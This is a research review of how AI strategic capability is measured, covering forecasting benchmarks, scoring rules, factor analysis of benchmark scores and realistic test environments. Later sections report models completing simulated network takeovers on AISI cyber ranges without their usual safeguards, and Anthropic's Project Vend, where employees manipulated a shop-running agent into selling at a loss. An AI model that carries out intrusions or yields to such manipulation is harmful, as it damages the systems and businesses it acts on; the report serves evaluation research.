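Some models do little more than copy the market price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions and repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own test models had a median score of 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but copying it unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models had no web search, so the comparison doesn't show how well a system like Cassi's would do without the price.

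Good Judgment also cites a backtest by the *Financial Times* on the US central bank's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did as well as the market but, according to its explanations, it relied heavily on market forecasts. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the chance in the low 90s.

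### Humans and AI systems on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI systems the same live questions, so the human baseline is current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | AI team's score against professionals |
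|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's July argument, which relied on the professionals' large leads in these tournaments, therefore no longer holds. However, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every AI system. The AI team contained only the ten best systems, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

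On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to the public, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants had forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

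The exact rankings depend partly on luck. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 August, when AI systems were first, fourth and fifth. The scoring rewards entrants for being close to the right answer for a long time, which favours software that can update every forecast around the clock. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. But the result agrees with those of the Metaculus tournaments, and de Neufville now considers AI systems close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he thought they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, one of the startups in the field.

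### Events years away

The Cup covers about four months, and nobody has rigorously tested AI systems on questions that take years to resolve. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an advantage on those questions.

Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) points out that forecasters get little practice at long-range questions, because feedback takes years. Their habit of expecting things to change more slowly than people think works well over three months but may fail over ten years. AI progress may be an example. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year.

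*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) shortens the wait for outcomes by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. A model reads a report on the position at turn 60 and forecasts events up to turn 270, and the researchers then let the game's built-in AI play on. Nine models from 2025 had an average Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%.

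The models also underestimated the risk of distant setbacks. When they gave a civilization a 10% chance of falling below a certain amount of money, it did so about half the time at the longest range. A game's turns don't correspond to years of real history, and ten people who tried some of the questions did no better than spreading their probabilities evenly would have. So the results are evidence that distant questions are hard, but not that people would answer them better.

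### From predicting events to choosing actions

A strategist needs to know how the future depends on her actions. Suppose a company is considering a price cut. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that it will lose customers this year. A *conditional* forecast, P(Y | X), gives the chance that it will lose customers (Y) if it cuts prices (X). A *causal* forecast, P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance that it would lose customers if it cut prices for a reason unrelated to market conditions.

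Conditional and causal forecasts can point in opposite directions. Suppose demand is weak in half of all years, and companies cut prices in 80% of weak years but 20% of strong ones. The chance of losing customers is as follows.

| | With a price cut | Without a price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Weak year | 60% | 70% |
| Strong year | 10% | 20% |
| Conditional forecast | 50% | 30% |
| Causal forecast | 35% | 45% |

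A price cut reduces the risk of losing customers by ten percentage points in either kind of year. But companies that cut prices mostly do so in weak years, so 50% of them lose customers (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 30% of companies that don't cut prices. A manager who treated these accurate conditional forecasts as advice would keep prices high and increase the risk.

One way to get closer to a causal forecast, described in Astral Codex Ten, is to ask for a separate conditional forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten circumstances with two possibilities each would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, forecasts, which is too many for people but feasible for an AI system. The result would still be misleading if the list left out an important circumstance, such as weak demand in this example. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how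 well it works.

AI systems appear to be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. According to a November 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, FRI had found a significant gap about a year earlier, and the models seemed to partly misunderstand what a condition was. The experts interviewed for the post expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and declined to say whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. FRI was preparing a new test.

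Researchers can test causal questions in Freeciv by copying a saved game, changing one thing and letting both versions continue. Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic in one experiment and gave it 500 gold in another. They told nine models about the change, and each model's new forecasts predicted the altered game more accurately, on average, than its original forecasts did.

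However, in a small test of the switch to a republic, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 without the change to 0.360 with it. With a meaningless condition instead, the score was 0.165, so the conditional wording wasn't the cause. The two findings are compatible if the altered games were harder to predict. Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations and note that skill at predicting Freeciv's rule-based players may not transfer to opponents who adapt.

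Outside games, researchers can't observe what would have happened if a different decision had been made, so they have to estimate it. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests forecasts of how five policy changes affected activity on a fact-checking system at Weibo, a Chinese social network. The researchers fit a statistical model to the data from before each change, project what would have happened without it, and compare this with what did happen. If the projection is wrong, the forecasts are scored against a wrong answer. A randomised trial is more reliable because it includes an untreated group. *DeepImagine* (2026) has models predict the results of clinical trials, using only trials with no published results before 31 August 2025. However, clinical trials don't involve a rival who responds to the doctor's plans.

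*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on 40 policy evaluations whose answers came from published research. The models could use causal knowledge, but they failed when the right answer was counterintuitive. This is a serious weakness in a strategist, because opponents often prepare for the obvious move.

### Why nobody can score the action not taken

Even a perfect conditional forecaster would be hard to reward properly. Suppose a company asks an adviser about two plans and always chooses the one with the better forecast. She believes plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 10%. If she says so, the company chooses A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that A has a 5% chance, the company chooses B, and her expected score improves to 0.09 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody will discover that she lied about A, because the company never tries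 it.

The underlying reason, according to *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), is that the company makes only one decision, so it observes only one of the outcomes that the adviser forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that if the company always picks the most promising action, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike fully solves this problem.

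The company could instead choose at random while strongly favouring the plan that looks better, as *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains. Suppose it picks that plan 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the pick it made, 0.95 or 0.05. On average, both forecasts now count equally, and claiming 5% for plan A adds (0.50 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, to her expected score. Showing one website visitor in twenty the worse design does little harm, but a government can't choose the worse response to an invasion that often to keep its advisers honest.

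Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Suppose an analyst warns that a neighbouring country has a 90% chance of attacking, so the government sends troops to the border and the neighbour gives up the plan. The warning may have prevented the attack, but it scores poorly, with a squared error of 0.81. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that in some cases like this, no single forecast can be correct, because announcing it makes it wrong.

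The analyst could avoid the contradiction with two conditional forecasts, such as a 90% chance of attack if the government does nothing and 10% if it sends troops. But only one of them could be checked against what happens, and the value of the advice depends on the difference between the two. A good Brier score therefore doesn't establish that a forecaster gives good advice. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), which combines model forecasts with other sources, likewise says that its improvements are in accuracy, not the quality of decisions.

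### Picking successful ventures

Businesses often have to choose which of several projects to back, and *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) applies forecasting to that choice. Forecasters read anonymous summaries, of about 500 words, of 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predicted which would raise the most.

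The researchers collected all the forecasts within a 72-hour window in late 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so known outcomes could not have contaminated them. They posted the forecasts online before the results came in. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's place in that model's ranking. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on camera without outside help.

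| Forecaster | Correlation with actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best human's score is about 60% of pairs in the paper's introduction and discussion, but 67% in its detailed results. Gemini's lead over this investor in correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063), though Gemini was clearly better than the managers (p = 0.001). Since Gemini was the best of 20 models, some of its lead may be luck. In a second sample of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

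The managers scored low partly because each of them did little work. Together they made only slightly more than one judgment per comparison, so a single careless answer could decide a result.

For an investor, picking the few big successes matters more than ranking every project correctly. The managers' top five picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, while the best investor's picks raised 50%. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the actual top five's total, so this measure depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked it.

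Csaszar and colleagues define strategic foresight as the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they happen, which is a useful part of strategic capability but not all of it. The forecasters didn't run the projects, and no founder or competitor could react to their choices. The researchers say an important next test would be in settings where competitors or regulators react to a choice. A company that used Gemini to choose a market to enter, for example, would also need to know whether its arrival would start a price war.

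## Whether one ability lies behind the different scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at predicting which projects would raise the most money. If one strategic ability lies behind this and other strategic skills, a company could reasonably hope that the model would also negotiate well with suppliers or anticipate a rival's price cut. If there are several abilities, or if the scores agree only because some models are better at everything, the company would have to test each skill separately.

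### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis models the correlations between many tests as the result of a few unobserved quantities, called factors. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how closely the test's scores follow that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

Suppose many models take four tests, with loadings on a single factor of 0.9 for card games, 0.8 for bargaining, 0.7 for Diplomacy and 0.6 for forecasting. The correlation between two tests should then be the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for card games and bargaining and 0.42 for Diplomacy and forecasting. Real data may not fit a single factor, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. If card games correlated with bargaining, and Diplomacy with forecasting, but the two pairs were unrelated, the analysis would need two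 factors.

A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. Here the average is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36)/4, or about 58%. With two or more factors, many sets of loadings fit the correlations equally well, so how the variance is divided among the factors is partly the analyst's choice.

Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. It doesn't account for errors specific to one test, so its percentages of explained variance tend to be higher.

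### Same ability, different method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske warned that two tests may agree only because they use the same method. They proposed measuring several abilities, each by several methods. Scores for the same ability from different methods should agree more than scores for different abilities from the same method. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results for bargaining and lie detection.

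| Pair of tests | If ability matters most | If method matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining in a game and bargaining with people | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bargaining in a game and lie detection in a game | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bargaining in a game and lie detection with people | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the last column, the game scores may mostly reflect how well a model follows a long rulebook.

Most of such a table is empty for the strategic tests. Dashes mark pairs without a figure, though researchers may have measured some of them.

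| | Long strategy games | Diplomacy | Negotiation | Wargames | Forecasting | General capability (LMArena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated card games | — | — | 0.82 | — | — | 0.65 to 0.85 (implied) |
| Long strategy games | | — | — | — | — | — |
| Diplomacy | | | — | — | — | 0.65 |
| Negotiation | | | | — | — | — |
| Wargames | | | | | — | — |
| Forecasting | | | | | | — |

The implied range follows from the partial correlation that Shadarevian and colleagues published for GENSTRAT, allowing for rounding.

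Only one of the 15 pairs of strategic tests has a figure for how closely the scores agree. That pair is GENSTRAT's card games and its bargaining game, which measure different abilities by the same method because they share an engine. A better check would be to give the same models PieArena's negotiations as well. If bargaining is a distinct ability, GENSTRAT's bargaining scores should agree more closely with the PieArena results than with GENSTRAT's card-game scores. SPIN-Bench tested one set of models on puzzles, board games and Diplomacy, and a similar design with more models could provide figures for several other pairs.

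### General factors in language models

Tests of knowledge and reasoning have supplied far more data. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, health and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people.

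The difference may be partly because models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes their scores more reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests are also fairly similar, and many of their questions come from one collection, MMLU. Three tests of specialised knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as psychologists do in people. They found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. However, none of the 12 tests involves an opponent, so the study can't show whether strategic skill depends on the same general factor.

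*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether the general factor changes over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. Among the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

Krakauer then compared models from two shorter periods. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built larger versions of the same kind of model, which improved every score together, and later began to specialise.

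With seven models in each period, the drop could easily be due to chance. It could also be a ceiling effect, because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models close to the maximum have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations. Krakauer found no second component larger than random data could produce in any of the significance tests. Only four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models appeared, had the necessary scores, which is too few for such a test.

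Krakauer also argues that the general component hides trade-offs between skills. After the component was removed, the average correlation between the five benchmarks was −0.24, but removing it would produce a value close to this whatever the models are like. The component gives the benchmarks almost equal weight, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to about zero. If those remainders also have equal variance across models, their average correlation must be about −1/4.

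The differences between pairs are more informative. Scores on competition mathematics correlated positively with scores on advanced science questions (+0.59), as did scores on school arithmetic with those on programming (+0.53), but school arithmetic and advanced science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). These groupings are a reason to look for separate abilities in a larger sample.

### Scores that rise together

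Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Scores on any two tests will therefore correlate in a sample that mixes old and new models, even if the tests have nothing else in common. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age.

In Krakauer's data, a model's release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the main benchmarks. With a straight-line time trend removed, the first component still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost, so this adjustment only partly solves the problem.

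A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two tests would agree among models of equal general ability. If the tests correlate at r₁₂ with each other, and at r₁ and r₂ with general ability, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose a negotiation test and a Diplomacy test correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.85 with general ability. The partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.7225)) = 0.035 / 0.230 ≈ 0.15.

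Controlling for general ability therefore reduces the correlation from 0.80 to 0.15. If the first test correlated with general ability at 0.85 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.28, almost twice as high. Studies with a dozen models, such as the Diplomacy benchmark, can't measure correlations precisely enough to distinguish 0.85 from 0.90.

A partial correlation can also be too high if the measure of general ability is poor. GENSTRAT's 50 games, for example, correlated at 0.95 with the six new games, and LMArena correlated with the new games at 0.72. Suppose LMArena correlated equally well with the original 50. The formula then gives

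(0.95 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90,

which matches the published partial correlation. But the same numbers would arise if both sets of games measured nothing except general ability, and LMArena measured that ability imperfectly, with a correlation of about 0.74. LMArena ratings also depend on the style of a model's answers, so this is quite possible. The 0.90 therefore shows that the two sets of games share something LMArena misses, but not that it is a separate strategic skill. Controlling for several different measures of general ability would be a stronger test.

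### Removing the effect of size

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, included model size in a factor analysis of scores from 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking objects as they change places. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that was predictable from the model's number of parameters.

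Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size. In an ordinary factor analysis, each score is a weighted sum of abilities plus an error. Kearns made each ability depend in turn on size:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder,

where w measures how strongly the ability rises with size. A model can therefore be better or worse at something than its size would suggest. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for the fact that progress slows near the maximum.

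The ordinary analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. When the analysis included model size and used transformed scores, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. One mainly affected simple counting and parsing, another mainly affected tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgment, and the third mainly affected tasks with many steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor, like the one Ilić and Gignac found, was mostly a proxy for model size.

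The thesis's results cast doubt on that conclusion. When the scores were transformed but not adjusted for size, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance, almost exactly the same as with the adjustment. The transformation, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In the ordinary analysis, size also accounted for only 47% of the variance in that factor, so something else must contribute to it.

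Including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity, according to two standard criteria. Kearns also tested whether the new factors predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis better than an earlier method did. They did so on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

The number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount and quality of a model's training data. Kearns adjusted for size and Krakauer for release date, but neither adjusted for both. Training budget could still explain much of the agreement between scores that remains in both studies after these adjustments.

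### Different rankings on different tasks

If there were only one strategic ability, models should rank in much the same order on every strategic task, apart from chance. In GENSTRAT's 50 games, they mostly did. The variance from models being relatively better at some games was about a third of the variance from overall strength (0.34, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.54). Without Llama, which was far weaker than the rest, the ratio rose to 0.65, but the interval (0.14 to 1.31) is too wide to say which variance was larger. Some of the game-specific variance came from strong models pulling further ahead on some games than on others, which doesn't require a second ability.

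*Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, a Stanford student project by Sattiraju, looked for separate abilities within poker. It gave seven models 11,000 poker decisions and compared their answers with those of a program that computes near-optimal play. When the analysis could use any number of abilities, one worked best. But it predicted answers left out of the fitting much better when Sattiraju sorted the decisions by the right action (fold, check, call or bet) and gave each model a separate ability for each action.

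However, the single-ability analysis was easy to beat because, on average, it predicted unseen answers less well than giving every answer a 50% chance of being correct. It probably fitted a lot of noise, since it estimated each question's properties from the answers of at most seven models.

Some of the differences in ranking also reflect habits rather than skills. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest overall accuracy, at 27%, but the highest estimated ability on questions where calling was right, because it called indiscriminately. It ranked last for every other action.

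*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, found large differences between model families in more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The families differed in how readily they forgave or exploited other players, and the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on some of them. A model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios predicted about half the variance in its behaviour in new ones (R² = 0.51). These propensities are stable, but they don't show that a model is better at one kind of strategy than another.

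Such propensities can still affect scores. A forgiving model may do well with cooperative partners and badly with ruthless ones, so two tests with similar partners could agree because they reward the same tendency rather than the same skill. This is less likely in GENSTRAT's zero-sum card games, where models of similar strength chose the same action in response to identical prompts more often than models from the same company did. Zero-sum games often have a clearly better move for a skilled player to find, so they leave less room for temperament than mixed-motive games do.

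### Are some people consistently better negotiators?

Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In a 2008 study by Elfenbein and colleagues, each participant negotiated with several others, which let the researchers separate a person's own consistency from the luck of meeting an easy partner. Stable differences between people explained 46% of the variation in objective results and 19% of the variation in how negotiators felt about their results. Few of the personality traits measured predicted who would do well. A 2013 review by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that intelligence and personality help predict results, contrary to an older consensus.

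Some people seem to be better negotiators than others, at least within one kind of exercise. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, that is still only one ability measured by one method. It doesn't show that someone who gets a good price for a car would also get good terms in a peace treaty.

People are also easier to study in one respect, which is that adult human brains vary far less in size than AI models do. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the largest model had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. When two tests of human negotiators agree, a size difference that large can be ruled out as the explanation.

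### Factors and mechanisms

Even a clear general factor wouldn't prove that models have a general strategic ability. Krakauer distinguishes between a factor as a statistical summary of scores and as their cause, a distinction that psychologists have debated for more than a century. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability.

Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share 25 skills on average, so they will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the average correlation between human intelligence tests. With 12 such tests, the first principal component would explain about (1 + 11 × 0.5)/12, or 54%, of the variance. An analyst might call this component general intelligence, although no skill in the example is more general than any other.

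Factor analysis also describes differences between models rather than how any one of them works. Richer schools may have both better orchestras and better football teams, even though playing the violin and playing football are different skills. Similarly, a company with a large budget can pay for better training in mathematics, programming and negotiation. Its models will then score well on all three, even if they handle each in a different way. An ability that every model has to the same degree also won't appear as a factor, because it creates no differences between them.

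To find a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change something within a single model. They could train one copy of a model on bargaining and another, for the same length of time, on an unrelated task such as spelling, then compare the two copies at card games, Diplomacy and forecasting. If the first copy improved at all three and the second didn't, the tests would probably rely on a shared skill. If the first improved only at bargaining, the correlations between scores across models would more likely come from how companies build the models.

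## Why realistic tests against adapting opponents are scarce

Researchers could train one copy of a model on bargaining to see whether the skill carries over to card games or Diplomacy, but those are artificial tests too. To find out whether the skill carries over outside such tests, they would have to test the model in a setting whose moves and opponents they don't control.

Suppose a model runs a bakery, and an established bakery across the street wants to keep its customers. A realistic test of this kind would have five properties:

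- Nobody fixes the moves in advance. The model might offer to supply a nearby school, even if the tester never thought of it.
- The opponent learns. If the model cuts its prices every Monday, the rival notices and prepares.
- Consequences last. A supplier whom the model cheats in March may refuse it credit in June.
- There are several ways to win, such as selling cheap bread to many people or wedding cakes to a few.
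- The outcome is independent. The bakery's profit doesn't depend on what the tester or another model thinks of its strategy.

Few tests combine all five properties, though each is fairly common on its own. CivBench has several types of victory, the rivals in Vending-Bench Arena respond to one another, and players in adjudicated wargames can attempt anything.

### How recent environments compare

Several environments from 2025 and 2026 come close to realistic tests against adapting opponents in some respects. In *ASIWorld* (2026), agents survive, fight and build in a persistent game world, and choose their own goals after ten introductory lessons. In FrontierCyber, described in Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026), models attack real phones, databases and networks that keep their usual defences. Irregular, the security lab behind it, doesn't plant bugs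 for them to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks for models to attack, including The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

Other tests take place in real institutions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it through Apple's review. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) instead replays past trading on Kalshi. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a model run a real shop.

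| Environment | Open-ended moves | Opponents who learn | Lasting consequences | Several ways to win | Independent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ASIWorld* | Within the game | Computer-controlled characters | Within a seven-hour run | Yes | Progress in the game |
| The Last Ones | Yes | None | Within a run | One planned route | Steps completed |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Automatic protection only | Within a run | Yes | Administrator's password data |
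| FrontierCyber | Yes | Existing defences | Within a run | Yes | Partly, with some expert judgment |
| App Store test | Yes | Reviewers, but no rivals | Yes | One goal | Apple's approval |
| *Prediction Arena* | Trades only | Yes | Yes, through gains and losses | Yes | Profit |
| *PredictionMarketBench* | Trades only | None | Within an episode | Yes | Simulated profit |
| Project Vend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Profit |

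Only Project Vend has all five properties, and it is also one of the hardest to use for comparing models.

### Networks that nobody defends

In The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step takeover of a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

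This network had no human defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a noisy attack could score as well as a stealthy one. AISI acknowledged that it couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and planned new ranges (simulated networks) with monitoring and real-time responses.

Zero Energy, from December 2026, is a step in that direction. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no intentionally planted route for an attacker. The models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

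Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no person or AI responded to the attack. Some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

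These results are strong evidence of technical problem-solving but much weaker evidence of strategic capability, because the people who designed the defences made their choices before the attack began. A live defender might watch the intruder to learn its aim, leave false documents for it to find, or close a route just before the intruder needed it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

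Some researchers have begun to use AI agents as defenders in simulated networks. An attacker's success rate then depends on how good the defender is, just as a player's rating in a game depends on the other players in the pool.

### Profit as a criterion

Models do face adapting opponents in live prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena*, models can search the web and buy contracts on either side of a question, and on Polymarket they also choose which questions to trade on. Other traders may change their strategies, and if enough of them copy a profitable strategy, it stops being profitable.

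Profit is also a ready-made criterion for the tester, but it depends heavily on luck. Suppose contracts cost 50 cents and pay $1 if they are right. A skilled model that picks the right side 55% of the time earns an average of 5 cents per contract before fees. Over 100 independent contracts it would earn $5 on average, but it has an 18% chance of making no profit. A model that picks sides at random also has an 18% chance of earning at least $5. A tester would need roughly 780 contracts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the skilled model from a random one.

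Selective reporting makes this worse. If ten developers each let a model trade 100 contracts at random, the chance that at least one makes a profit of $5 or more is about 87% (1 − 0.816¹⁰). The developers whose models lost money have little reason to publish. Developers could avoid this bias by announcing before the first trade which account counts and when the test ends.

The outcomes of the contracts may be correlated. A model that bets on one party in 20 elections on the same day could win or lose nearly all of the bets together, so its record provides much less evidence than 20 independent bets would. Real advantages over the market are also likely to be small, judging by ForecastBench, where even the best AI system improved only slightly on market prices.

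Arora and Malpani built a repeatable trading test by replaying four past episodes involving cryptocurrency, weather and sports. Each agent faces the same recorded orders, and the simulator charges realistic fees, which can turn frequent trading into a loss. But the recorded traders can't react to the agent, so the test lacks the adapting opponents found in a live market.

Even in a live market, a small account barely affects prices. The model can make money by predicting events better than other traders, without influencing anyone. Profit from small trades is therefore better evidence of forecasting skill than of skill at persuading people or building alliances.

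### A shop whose customers tried to cheat it

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude's instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make Claude misbehave and got it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop lost money in its first phase.

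Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a more successful second phase, with newer models. Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing ordinary sales, and it rarely had a week with a loss. It still did badly against customers who wanted to trick it.

One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second AI agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote on the chief executive's name, someone claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim, then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. When someone reported thefts, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below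 California's minimum wage.

These episodes reveal weaknesses that a prepared set of negotiations could easily miss. But the improvement in profits doesn't show how much better the model had become, because Anthropic changed so much else. Claudius received better search tools, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

The AI chief executive shows how hard it is to separate the effects of these changes. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite this agent.

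The customers also changed. Employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would raise profits even if the model had not improved. Anthropic later gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* access to Claudius, and they found new ways to get free goods.

A fairer comparison would run two shops at the same time, with different models but the same tools, and randomly assign customers to them. One unusually persistent customer could still decide the result, so the experiment would need many pairs of shops.

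### How many trials a comparison needs

To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials for each system. The last column of the table shows how long both sets of trials would take if each trial lasted a week and they ran one at a time.

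| True success rates | Trials for each system | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | Almost 15 years |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 3.5 years |
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 8 months |

For card games, 770 trials is a small number, since GENSTRAT's tournament had more than 40,000 matches. Simulated attacks are slower, but they can run in parallel. Help Net Security reported that the median Zero Energy run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 385 runs with each model would cost about $230,000, which a government institute or a large AI company could afford. Week-long exercises with people are much harder to run in parallel because each one needs its own opponents.

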